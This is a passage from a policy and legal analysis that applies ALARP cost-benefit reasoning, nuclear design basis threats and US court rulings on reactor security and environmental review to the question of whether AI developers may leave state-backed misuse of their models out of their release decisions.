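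HSE also wants duty-holders to consider the "full picture" rather than one hazard, location or period in isolation. It was thinking of the people exposed to a hazard. To assess a nuclear plant, for example, analysts imagine a child who is always in the nearest house, someone who regularly eats the local food most affected by discharges, and someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout an accident. Analysts might miss a danger if they left out any of these people.

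Applying the same method to attackers goes beyond what HSE wrote, but the reason for the method still holds, because specialist teams and states may each expose a weakness that an imagined amateur would not.

Under the full-picture rule, if a measure costs too much across a whole system, the duty-holder must still check whether it is practicable in particular places where the risk is high or the cost is low. For example, verifying every user's identity might be excessive for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it might be able to cheaply verify the few who want help with advanced virology. Their requests probably include many of those that a weapons programme would make.

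### Testing one precaution at a time

Under ALARP, a duty-holder compares the cost of each possible precaution with the reduction in risk it would bring. The developer therefore cannot dismiss an attacker just because its safeguards would fail to stop him. A precaution might slow a state programme down, force it to use several accounts or leave it with fewer useful answers. If any of these effects lowers the programme's chance of success, the developer must weigh that benefit against the precaution's cost.

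UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from an association of pipeline operators, expresses the test as a ratio. A duty-holder may refuse a precaution only if

> cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The factor is the number of times by which cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion becomes gross. Take a developer that is considering an identity check for some of its customers. All the figures are invented. Without the check, state misuse of the model causes 12 expected deaths a year, and with it, 9. If preventing a death is worth £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, then:

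> Deaths avoided = 12 − 9 = 3 a year
>
> Benefit = 3 × £2 million = £6 million a year
>
> Highest cost the developer must accept = £6 million × 10 = £60 million a year

The developer can refuse the check only if it costs more than £60 million a year. It can't refuse just because the check would prevent 3 deaths and leave 9.

Leaving states out of the calculation could reverse the decision. Suppose the check costs £20 million a year and also cuts expected deaths from novices from 1 to 0.8. If the developer counts only novices, it has to spend at most £4 million, so it rejects the check. If it also counts states, that limit rises to £64 million and it has to adopt the check.

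The £2 million is roughly HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million adjusted for inflation. HSE took the 2001 figure from the appraisal of road schemes, and it reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If a one-in-100,000 reduction is worth about £10 to the average person, preventing one death among 100,000 people is worth about £1 million.

HSE sets no fixed disproportion factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE also believes the judgement should reflect society's greater aversion to accidents that kill many people at once, which supports a high factor for an attack by a state.

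Since nobody knows how many deaths the check would prevent, the developer should also try other assumptions. HSE expects this sensitivity analysis especially from a duty-holder that uses the figures to argue against a precaution. The table gives the highest yearly cost the developer would have to accept.

| Deaths avoided a year | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4 million | £6 million | £20 million |
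| 3 | £12 million | £18 million | £60 million |
| 6 | £24 million | £36 million | £120 million |

Under all of these assumptions, the developer would have to adopt a check that cost £3 million a year and could refuse one that cost £150 million. If the cost fell between those figures, it would have to defend its estimates. Uncertainty about states therefore makes some decisions hard, but it doesn't justify skipping the cheap precautions. If several options pass the test, HSE expects the duty-holder to choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

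The cost side includes installing, running and maintaining the precaution, and any direct loss of productivity. The developer must subtract any savings the precaution brings, such as less payment fraud. The developer's ability to pay is irrelevant, so a struggling start-up would face the same test as a rich company with an equally dangerous model.

These rules have a gap, because they count only the burden a precaution places on the duty-holder. If a biologist can't pass the identity check and abandons a vaccine project, the loss may barely affect the developer's accounts. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes a broader test from the law of negligence, which also weighs how far a precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would prevent many crashes but make cars nearly useless. A developer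 should likewise count lost research, which in some cases might be the strongest argument against a check.

The cost of a precaution also depends on when the developer first considers it. HSE accepts that a safety measure required in a new plant may be unreasonable to fit to an old one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release and neglecting earlier choices, such as changing a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons. Those choices matter most against the strongest attackers. A state that steals the weights bypasses the identity check and the classifiers, but it would still have to supply any weapons knowledge the model had not learned.

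A developer that first considers state attackers a week before launch may find that it can remove dangerous knowledge only by retraining the model, at a cost that now looks grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It could have avoided much of that cost by considering them earlier. HSE requires duty-holders to consider risks over a project's whole life when they choose a design, so a developer following its rules would consider excluded attackers before training began.

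### What ALARP does not settle

A developer could take every precaution that passes the test and still release a very dangerous model. If nothing affordable would reduce the 12 expected deaths from state programmes, the release could be ALARP even though the total exceeded the developer's limit of 10. A release might also be well under the limit but fail ALARP because the developer had refused a cheap precaution. Fraser and Bello y Villarino similarly argue, about medical devices and AI, that a risk may still be too high for the benefits after a company has reduced it as far as it can.

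ALARP seldom forbids an activity outright, whereas HSE rules out activities in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits. Under ALARP, if a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE cannot reject that design to stop the business and can only ask how to make the design safer. HSE expects this to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. A company that sells a general assistant could probably do so without offering advanced virology help to anonymous customers, whereas a company that sells a specialist biology model could more plausibly claim that such help was essential.

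A developer also cannot satisfy ALARP by pointing to what its competitors do. HSE warns that a practice may not be good practice even if the whole industry follows it. If every AI company leaves state attackers out of its safety case, each still has to show that it has taken the reasonably practicable steps. Equally, an unusually strict precaution does not become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it.

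In most industries, duty-holders can avoid this analysis by following good practice that HSE has recognised. For a new technology with no such practice, HSE expects them to follow whatever existing practice applies, then return to first principles and compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. AI developers would have to do this for state attackers.

### Attackers who adapt

Engineers developed ALARP mainly for accidents such as rockfalls, which don't adapt to safeguards as attackers can. For example, a state that fails an identity check may set up a front company. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and that efforts to combine them have met practical difficulties.

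When attackers adapt, a precaution's benefit becomes smaller and harder to estimate. In the example, if front companies halved the check's effect, it would prevent 1.5 deaths a year instead of 3, and the most the developer would have to spend would fall to £30 million. The check might also lead a state to steal the weights instead. Some precautions move risk elsewhere, such as a fan that clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them at the neighbours. Under HSE's rule, the duty-holder must subtract the new risk from the benefit if it comes from the same hazard. If theft added one expected death a year, the check's net benefit would fall by that amount. The developer could refuse a precaution that attackers could get around completely, because it would have no benefit.

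The British Parliament has already applied the standard to deliberate attacks. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law, covers public venues and events. According to the Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 statutory guidance*, those responsible for certain larger venues and events must take reasonably practicable steps to make them less vulnerable to terrorism. ProtectUK, a counter-terrorism advice service, puts the threshold for this stronger duty at more than 800 people. The duty covers both the chance of an attack and the physical harm it would do.

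The Act has no track record yet, because it will not come into force before April 2027, as Withers' *Home Office issues statutory guidance* (2026) notes. It also covers places terrorists might attack rather than products they might use. Even so, Parliament evidently did not think an intelligent adversary made the test unworkable. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) goes some way towards applying the test to models, since its definition of model risk includes harm from misused outputs. However, that paper deals with models in safety-critical work, where misuse is more likely to mean a mistake than an attack.

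### Harm too large to weigh

Severity could cause more trouble than adaptation. Feakins and colleagues observe that a conventional risk assessment would seem to assign infinite severity to a release with even a negligible chance of causing human extinction. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer could still refuse a precaution whose cost was grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

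That solution fails if the severity is infinite. Any reduction in the chance of an infinite loss would have infinite value, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to take every precaution that had any effect, which is what ALARP is supposed to avoid.

The comparison still works for most misuse, because the harm would be terrible but finite. In the earlier example of a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of 1.2 million deaths, removing the risk entirely would be worth £24 million a year at £2 million per death. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £240 million a year.

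Nobody knows the probability. If it were one in 1,000, the same calculation would give £24 billion. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. In this case, that approach could justify almost any expense. A developer can therefore use ALARP to identify cheap precautions that it should take on any plausible estimate, but for the worst harms ALARP gives no reliable point at which to stop spending. Someone has to decide separately whether the risk is acceptable at all.

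### The lack of a legal duty

No law currently places an ALARP duty on AI developers for what attackers do with their models. HSE (2026) told its board in January that existing law already requires duty-holders to manage the risks of using AI in their workplaces, but those risks are very different from the risk of a foreign weapons programme using a commercial model. HSE says it is still developing its approach to AI. Feakins and colleagues add that the field lacks the established regulations and standards that companies in other industries use to derive their safety requirements.

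A developer can therefore ignore ALARP without breaking the law. The case for following it rests on developers' own choice to use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the record of such cases in fields such as nuclear power, and that this justification fails if they drop the methods that made safety cases useful there. In Britain, one of those methods is ALARP. Another is to document what has been done about each residual risk and have a named "risk owner" decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A developer that borrowed only the format would have little right to cite the nuclear industry's record. If it also borrowed the methods, someone in the company would have to explicitly accept the risk from state attackers.

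The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act contained a duty that sounds stricter. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who compare drafts of the Act, it required companies to reduce the risks of "high-risk" AI systems "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost. Under the European Parliament's 2023 amendments, the test was instead whether a company had "reasonably" judged the remaining risks acceptable. Amendments from the Council, which represents the member states, covered only risks that a company could reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Even the Council's wording would not clearly exclude a state attacker, because a company can mitigate a risk without eliminating it.

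Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer the Parliament's approach, partly because of what happened with medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, and manufacturers then had to reduce risks without considering economics. Certification bodies reported that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, and one trade publication advised companies that wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document. An AI developer with an unlimited duty to reduce misuse by states would have a similar incentive to hide its reasoning, or to define states as out of scope. Under ALARP, it could refuse a precaution openly, but it would have to disclose the cost and the number of deaths it expected the precaution to prevent.

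## When protection against the strongest attackers can be left to governments

A developer that takes every affordable precaution may still be unable to stop a determined foreign state, and it might reasonably think that stopping one is its government's job. The best precedent for that view is civil nuclear power. Nuclear plant operators have to guard against armed groups and saboteurs, but American regulators decided in the 1960s that operators did not have to protect their reactors against a foreign enemy.

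### The Turkey Point reactors

Early in 1966, Florida Power & Light asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that then licensed reactors, for permission to build two at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who acted as his own lawyer, feared that Cuba might bomb them. He worried less about 1967 than about the whole period up to 2011, during which the company expected to run the reactors.

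The licensing board did not let him question witnesses about enemy attack. In September 1967 the Commission made its usual practice a regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. Applicants did not have to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the regulation when it took over reactor licensing in 1975.

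Siegel challenged both the building permits and the regulation in a federal appeals court, and lost. The court's opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), records three reasons that the Commission gave for its approach:

- A civilian company cannot accurately predict how an enemy would attack, or design a plant to withstand it.
- By long tradition the country relies on its armed forces for this, and all citizens share the burden.
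- Much of the relevant information is secret, and a public hearing is a bad place to discuss the rest.

The judges ruled that Congress had given the Commission the power to adopt the policy. They did not decide whether Cuba was a threat or whether the policy was wise. Congress had expected an applicant to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have by 1984. The Commission had in effect concluded that the added burden of proving the latter would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the judges saw no conflict between that conclusion and Congress's aims.

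The case helps AI developers more than the wording of the regulation suggests. The Commission freed the company from building defences against enemy attack, and it also left the risk of such an attack out of its decision to license the reactors. A developer that ignores state programmes when it decides on a release would be doing much the same. But at Turkey Point the choice was made by a federal agency, not by the power company, which had no authority to make it, and the agency understood that the armed forces would defend the plant and the whole nation would share the risk.

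### How a state sets a design basis threat

The 1967 regulation deals only with enemies of the state. For other attackers, governments write a design basis threat, which describes the capabilities an operator must be able to defeat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a guide to writing one, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). The guide does not bind states, but most follow the series it belongs to.

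1. **Gather information.** Intelligence agencies, police, armed forces and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about possible attackers, including their numbers, weapons, money, skills and helpers inside the plant.
2. **Screen for capability.** Officials may drop an attacker who could not cause unacceptable radiological harm.
3. **Screen for motive.** They may also drop an attacker who has neither the motive nor the intention, but the IAEA urges caution if he is highly capable.
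4. **Record each exclusion.** Officials write down why they dropped an attacker, and consider him again if new information affects those reasons.
5. **Describe the attackers who remain.** Officials group them into types with a believable mix of abilities. They do not simply combine the worst features of every group.
6. **Adjust for policy.** A wish for caution usually raises the assumed capabilities, and cost may lower them. Officials also consider how to divide the work between the state and operators, and whether the public and neighbouring countries will have confidence in the result.
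7. **Fit the description to the site and settle it.** Operators and other agencies comment, but a public authority makes the final decision.
8. **Review it.** The IAEA suggests doing this every 12 to 18 months, for example, and sooner if something changes the threat or the possible consequences.

Officials screening for capability are not allowed to drop an attacker on the grounds that the plant's existing security would defeat him. If they did, the operator could later remove the guards or fences that stopped him, since nothing in the design basis threat would require them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dropping novices from its list of threats because its classifiers stop them. It could later weaken the classifiers without appearing to increase any risk on the list.

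Some attackers will be too strong for any operator to stop. The state therefore sets a capability level above which it takes primary responsibility for protection and response. The operator may still have to help the state stop these attackers or limit the damage, and the state has to include such attackers in its contingency plan.

Officials can therefore leave an attacker out of the design basis threat either because they think he could not or would not do serious harm, or because they think he is so capable that the state must deal with him. It is safe for everyone to stop planning for him only in the first case.

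### Air attacks and the limits of private guards

The NRC faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), it defined the design basis threat as the largest adversary that private security forces could reasonably be expected to defend against. It added attacks by several groups at once, bombs carried by boat and cyberattacks, but left out attacks from the air. About 820 of the 919 public comments favoured physical barriers against aircraft, such as "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables built around a plant. The NRC replied that actively defending against aircraft required military weapons and was the job of other federal bodies.

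It still gave operators duties. In 2002 it told them to plan for the impact of an aircraft, and in 2006 it ordered further measures to limit the damage from large fires and explosions. It also held an exercise with the Department of Homeland Security, the military and the FBI to confirm what each would do in an air attack. Guards had to respond to any attack, even if they became less effective as it exceeded their capabilities.

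Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, argued in court that the NRC should not use what private guards could handle to decide which threats plants must prepare for. The group lost in 2009, when the judges held, according to Courthouse News, that adequate protection did not mean absolute protection. Its objection still has some merit, because an attack is no less dangerous when the guards are too weak to stop it. The government also may not defend against every attack that the guards cannot stop. The NRC acknowledged that it could not order the armed forces to protect a plant.

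Governments can also misjudge the threat. Deinken, in *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* (1974), criticised an Atomic Energy Commission study that played down the risk of sabotage after considering only a lone saboteur. AI safety cases that cover only novices have a similar flaw. Bunn, Roth and Tobey, in *Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities Against the Full Spectrum of Plausible Threats*, report that design basis threats vary greatly between countries. Nuclear security experts in several countries dismiss some methods as implausible even though criminals have already used them elsewhere. In 2009, for instance, a gang landed a helicopter on the roof of a Swedish cash depot, blew open the vault and flew off with the money. Much of the gang had travelled from Serbia.

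### Five conditions for leaving an attacker to the state

Neither the IAEA nor the NRC lists the conditions under which an operator may properly leave protection against an attacker to the state. The five conditions below are inferred from how the nuclear system works.

| Condition | How nuclear regulation meets it | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The state draws the line | A public authority sets the design basis threat after hearing from operators | Operators could save money by declaring attackers too strong for them |
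| The state knows the threat | Intelligence agencies contribute, and the NRC has reviewed threats since 1979 | Nobody would know how much risk the state was taking on |
| The state has the means to meet it | Governments control air defences, armed forces and airport security | Responsibility would pass to a body that could not act |
| The state has accepted the task | Agencies make contingency plans and hold joint exercises | Each side might assume that the other was dealing with the attacker |
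| The operator keeps helping | Operators prepare to limit damage, and guards respond to every attack | Operators would drop cheap and useful protections |

The 2007 rule shows why an operator should not decide for itself which threats to leave to the government. Industry representatives told the NRC that requiring operators to defend against any larger threat would be inconsistent with the 1967 exemption for enemies of the state. The NRC disagreed and kept the power to require defense against a stronger threat, for example if private guards gained better equipment. It also defined the threat by what attackers could do, regardless of their nationality or who sponsored them. If the industry's view had prevailed, a rule about foreign armies would have limited what operators had to do about terrorists.

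### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves which attackers to leave to governments. Zhang finds that governments have largely made developers disclose their practices on weapons-related and cyber misuse, rather than telling them which protections to use. When Anthropic broadened its exclusion of insiders in May 2025, it was amending a voluntary policy. A nuclear operator would have needed a public authority's agreement to make a similar change.

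Intelligence agencies know far more than any company about foreign weapons programmes, while developers know more about what their models can do and who is using them. Nuclear regulators deal with a similar split in knowledge by sharing secrets. The NRC, for example, gave classified details of the expected attackers to industry representatives with security clearance. Governments and AI developers could do the same, and a common way of describing attackers would make it easier. Zhang proposes rating them on six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

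But sharing what they know would not fill the gaps in their knowledge. In its February 2026 announcement of a new safety policy, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A threat review every 12 to 18 months may suit a reactor, but it could miss several generations of AI models. Under the IAEA's approach, a change in a plant that could lead to new consequences is a reason for an early review, and a much more capable model would be a comparable change.

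Whether governments have the means depends on how an attacker gets the model. If he steals the weights, developers have a good argument that they need government help. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and matched each of its five levels of attacker with a level of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, should stop most operations by the strongest attackers. A later document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND found that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its requirements include eight independent layers of security and, except where the model is in use, storage with no connection to the outside world.

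The experts disagreed most about these attackers. Some thought measures designed for the middle level would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND's finding is therefore a reasonable summary of divided opinion rather than a measured limit.

RAND has since become more optimistic, concluding in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that proven technology is enough to build SL5 data centres for running trained models. These centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that offers a model to the public over the internet would still have to change its product to use such a centre. But it can no longer say that SL5 is impossible for every use, and it would need to explain why its most dangerous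 models could not run in such a centre.

RAND's 2024 study covers only theft and copying of the weights, not misuse by people with ordinary access. The developer has most of the means to stop an attacker who has an account. It can see the requests, block the answers and close the account, and a government would need its cooperation to do any of this. An intelligence agency might recognise a customer as a front company for a weapons programme, but the developer would have to act on the warning. Export controls may not help much. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes frontier models as hard to control by such conventional legal means.

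It is harder to find a government that has accepted the task. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, it expected that making its models robust against misuse by states would probably be difficult or impossible to do alone. It hoped that governments would see the danger and work with it by the time this became necessary. By February 2026 it judged that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic has an interest in that judgement, because it gave the lack of collective action as one reason for promising less on its own. Still, a developer that expects a government to stop state misuse should be able to name the agency that has agreed to do so. Several current proposals would introduce government testing or approval of models, but this would not by itself give any agency that task.

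The remaining condition, continued help from the operator, is largely up to developers. They can keep their safeguards running for every customer, preserve records investigators might need, and warn the authorities about suspicious accounts. These steps may only slow a state down, as a nuclear plant's guards might only slow an army. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which contains a safeguards standard from the research group FAR.AI, reports that states have already used AI models in cyberattacks. Developers' efforts are uneven. In FAR.AI's tests, some companies' defences held up well while others failed quickly and cheaply, so an attacker who fails with one model can try another.

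### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Siegel feared that Cuba would attack a reactor in Florida. A weapons programme can misuse an AI model without attacking anything, by opening an account and using the product much as any other customer does. The reactor might have made a Cuban raid deadlier, but it would not have made Cuba's bombers more powerful. An AI model can make the attacker more capable, and uplift measures that increase.

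If a model could give substantial help with a weapon, letting a hostile state use it would be more like losing nuclear material that could be used in a bomb than like being bombed. The court in *Siegel* noted that Congress wanted companies to keep such material secure against loss or diversion, and wanted to deny it to people who were not loyal to the United States. The NRC's design basis threats covered theft as well as sabotage. The 1967 exemption therefore gives developers little support where the harm comes from access to the model.

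Geography also matters. To bomb Turkey Point, an enemy would have had to enter airspace that the American military defended. A foreign laboratory can use a model over the internet, or run stolen weights on its own computers, and do the dangerous work where no American official can inspect it. A regulator can't give orders to that laboratory, but it can give them to the developer, which controls access to the model. This is a reason to stop the attacker at the point of access.

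The people at risk may also live under other governments. The Atomic Energy Commission could at least claim to speak for the people an attack on an American reactor would endanger. An American agency cannot accept the risk of an engineered pandemic on behalf of India or Brazil. *Sovereign by necessity?* distinguishes "producer states", in practice the United States and China, from the "dependent states" that rely on their models. If only a producer state decided which attackers a developer could ignore, people in dependent states would share the risk without having a say.

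Finally, the government might itself be the user that a developer fears. The IAEA lists terrorists, criminals, extremists and insiders as potential adversaries, and the state's role is to protect against them. A developer cannot leave protection to its own government if that government's programme is the threat. On security, RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state trying to steal the weights secretly. It warns that protection will be significantly harder for a company if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. Against its own government, a developer has to rely on its own restrictions and on whatever independent courts, legislators or other countries can do.

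### What governments can do that developers cannot

Developers have a good case for relying on governments for part of the protection. Governments can intercept communications, recruit spies and compare reports with allies. A developer usually has to judge customers by their documents and requests, so a state programme that uses an ordinary biotechnology firm as cover may look harmless. Governments can also freeze a programme's money, impose sanctions on its suppliers and threaten retaliation, while a developer can do little more than refuse service and report what it knows.

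Governments may prevent attacks that no safeguard on a model would stop. Fear of retaliation might deter a state that could make a biological weapon without AI, but a classifier would do little to deter it. A developer that tried to take over this work could do harm, for example by cutting off legitimate scientists because of their nationality or accusing a foreign laboratory on weak evidence.

The Commission's worry about stifling a whole industry also applies here. If every developer had to prove that no state could ever misuse its model, none could release a capable one. But a limit on total risk does not require that proof, and a developer may count government measures that reduce that risk.

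In case A of the earlier hypothetical example, state programmes accounted for 12 of the 17 extra expected deaths a year, and the limit was 10. Suppose a government agreed to watch for state misuse of the model and act on the developer's warnings.

| Share of state risk that the new government action prevents | Expected deaths from state programmes | Total | Result against a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
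| None | 12 | 17 | Fails |
| Half | 6 | 11 | Fails |
| Two thirds | 4 | 9 | Passes |

The developer could subtract only the deaths it had reason to expect the government to prevent, and the rest would stay in the total. It also could not count the same protection twice. Fear of retaliation already discourages states from using biological weapons, so a sound estimate of 12 would include that effect. Only new government action, or a new reason to think that existing action works better than the developer had assumed, could lower the figure.

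## Whether an attacker's own choice relieves the developer of responsibility

A state's weapons programme exists only because its officials chose to create it, even if other governments fail to stop it. The developer had no part in that choice, and many people would say that the state, not the developer, is responsible for the resulting deaths. If they are right, the developer could leave the 12 expected deaths from state programmes out of its total without showing that anyone would prevent them.

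The argument runs as follows:

1. A state programme that uses a model to make a weapon does so freely and knows what it is doing.
2. When someone freely and knowingly causes harm, the harm belongs to him and not to people who made it easier.
3. A developer deciding on a release has to count only harm that belongs to the developer.
4. Therefore the developer does not have to count harm by state programmes.

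If an attacker's own choice relieved the developer of responsibility, it would do so for novices as well as states, since a lone terrorist also chooses to attack. The developer would then have no reason to build safeguards against him. A company that builds them has already accepted that it must count some harm that other people choose to do, so it needs a different reason for leaving out states. It might say that states are harder to stop or would succeed without the model, but neither reason depends on who chose to attack.

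A total-risk criterion also rules out the argument that an attacker's choice relieves the developer of responsibility. The uplift formula already includes attackers' choices, as the number of attempts per year. A developer may use a low number if few states would choose to attack, but it can't use zero just because the attackers are the ones who choose.

### The Diablo Canyon decision

American courts have faced a similar question in disputes over environmental reviews. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the significant environmental effects of a major decision before making it, but the law does not require a particular decision.

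In December 2001, Pacific Gas and Electric asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Sierra Club and a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the environmental review to cover a terrorist attack. They argued that the casks would be a target and would make an attack on the whole plant more likely. The NRC refused on four grounds. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006).

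| The NRC's ground | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| An attack is too far removed from the expected effects of a licence | An agency may ignore only "remote and highly speculative" events, and the NRC was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review because of this very threat |
| Nobody can determine the risk | The NRC could study likely methods of attack, weak points and releases of radiation without calculating the chance of an attack |
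| NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis | True, but the groups had asked for the range of likely effects, not the most extreme one |
| A public process is the wrong place for security secrets | The NRC could keep parts of the review secret, and could still listen to what the public had to tell it |

The court's answer about unknown risk easily applies to AI. Although a developer can't calculate how often states will try to misuse its model, it can test which parts of a weapons project the model helps with and consider what that help might lead to.

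The judges did not require agencies to consider every hostile act. In 1988 the same court had let the Air Force build an emergency communications network without studying nuclear war, because the link between the network and a nuclear war was too weak. After the Diablo Canyon ruling, the NRC could still study an attack, find the risk acceptable and approve the same casks.

### The Oyster Creek decision

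Three years later, another appeals court disagreed. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before extending its licence by 20 years, but on 31 March 2009 the Third Circuit ruled that the NRC did not have to. Legal Planet's post *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) identified the split between the courts within two weeks. Bauser (2009), in *Recent Court of Appeals Decision in New Jersey Dep't of Environmental Protection*, had already sent the opinion to the boards considering the proposed Yucca Mountain waste repository. Bauser was acting for the nuclear industry's trade association, which objected to how the repository's environmental statement dealt with terrorism.

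The Third Circuit required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the licence and the harm, a test it took from a 1983 Supreme Court case about Three Mile Island. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the NRC did not have to study the psychological effects of residents' fear of another accident if a reactor restarted. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a transport agency did not have to study the effects of more Mexican lorries on American roads, because the agency had no power to keep them out. The Third Circuit concluded that an agency is responsible roughly for what it can control.

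The NRC does not control the airspace above a reactor. An aircraft attack would succeed only if a terrorist attempted it and every agency responsible for preventing it failed. The court thought this causal chain was too long.

The court's test helps AI developers less than the result of the case suggests, because a developer that hosts its own model controls access to it. The judges also noted that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility, which arguably had a closer causal link to an attack than extending an old licence did. Releasing a new model is more like building a new facility than extending a licence.

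The court had a second, independent reason for its ruling. The NRC had already studied sabotage in a general report on licence renewals and found that the risk was small and the damage would be no worse than from a severe accident. New Jersey gave no evidence to the contrary. An AI developer that has studied only novices can't use this reasoning, because a state might do far more damage than the worst novice.

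The two courts also disagreed about what an agency's precautions prove. The Ninth Circuit thought that the NRC could not strengthen security against terrorists and still call an attack speculative. The Third Circuit replied that guarding against a risk does not create a duty to study it under NEPA. It has a point, since using an agency's precautions as evidence against it might discourage it from taking them. But the precautions show that the agency thought an attack was possible. Similarly, an AI company that employs investigators to look for state hackers shows that it thinks such hackers might misuse its models.

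### How the agencies responded

The NRC applied the Diablo Canyon ruling only in the states that the Ninth Circuit covers. In the *Memorandum and Order* on Oyster Creek, the commissioners turned New Jersey down "notwithstanding" that ruling. The NRC (2007) also refused to redraft another environmental statement to include terrorism, with Commissioner Jaczko dissenting. Defending the Oyster Creek order, the NRC argued that a terrorist attack would be a "superseding cause", a legal term for a later event that relieves the earlier actor of responsibility.

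The NRC had to comply at Diablo Canyon. Its staff added a supplement on terrorism to the environmental assessment, and the commissioners refused to hold a closed hearing on the secret evidence, according to a later court brief by San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace. The NRC again found no significant impact, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld its decision.

The Department of Energy did more than the courts required. In October 2006, the Ninth Circuit applied the Diablo Canyon ruling to a laboratory for dangerous microbes that the department planned at Livermore, California. About six weeks later, the department's environmental policy office issued *Need to Consider Intentional Destructive Acts in NEPA Documents* (2006), which told staff across the country to address sabotage and terrorism in every review, whether or not the project was nuclear.

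Staff could often adapt an existing accident analysis, since a fire or a plane crash does similar damage whether or not someone intends it, but they had to check that no attack could be worse than the accidents they had studied. The level of detail was to depend on the stakes, so a store of bomb material would need a thorough analysis and an office complex much less. The department studied the risk of terrorism at the Livermore laboratory, again found no significant impact and opened it in 2008.

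Both projects went ahead after the agencies had considered an attack, so a duty to consider a risk can exist without a duty to protect against it. The Supreme Court wrote in 1989 that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." In the Diablo Canyon case, the NRC accepted that its duties under NEPA were separate from its duties under nuclear safety law. So even though 10 CFR 50.13 excuses a company from building defences against an enemy, its regulator may still have to consider an attack before granting a licence.

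An AI developer that says it can't stop a state has explained why it can't protect people from that state, but not why its release decision should ignore what the state might do. The Third Circuit could excuse the NRC from studying an attack in one kind of review partly because the NRC dealt with attacks under its safety rules. If a developer leaves states out of its release decision, there may be no other process in which anyone considers them.

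### What the Supreme Court changed in 2025

NEPA has never applied to a private company's product launches, and the Supreme Court has since narrowed what it requires of federal agencies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, opponents of a planned railway in Utah's Uinta Basin argued that the agency approving it should have studied the oil drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Court ruled against them 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025).

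*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that an agency no longer has to analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, or outside its control. Courts must also give agencies substantial deference. Many agencies have since revised their rules with reference to the Supreme Court's *Eagle County* decision, according to SPR Law's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Federal Agency Review Under NEPA*.

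The case did not concern terrorism or expressly overrule the Diablo Canyon decision. An attack on a nuclear plant would release the plant's own radioactive material, whereas the oil wells and refineries were other people's projects. Still, an agency that sensibly explained why it left out an attack would now have a better chance in court, even in California.

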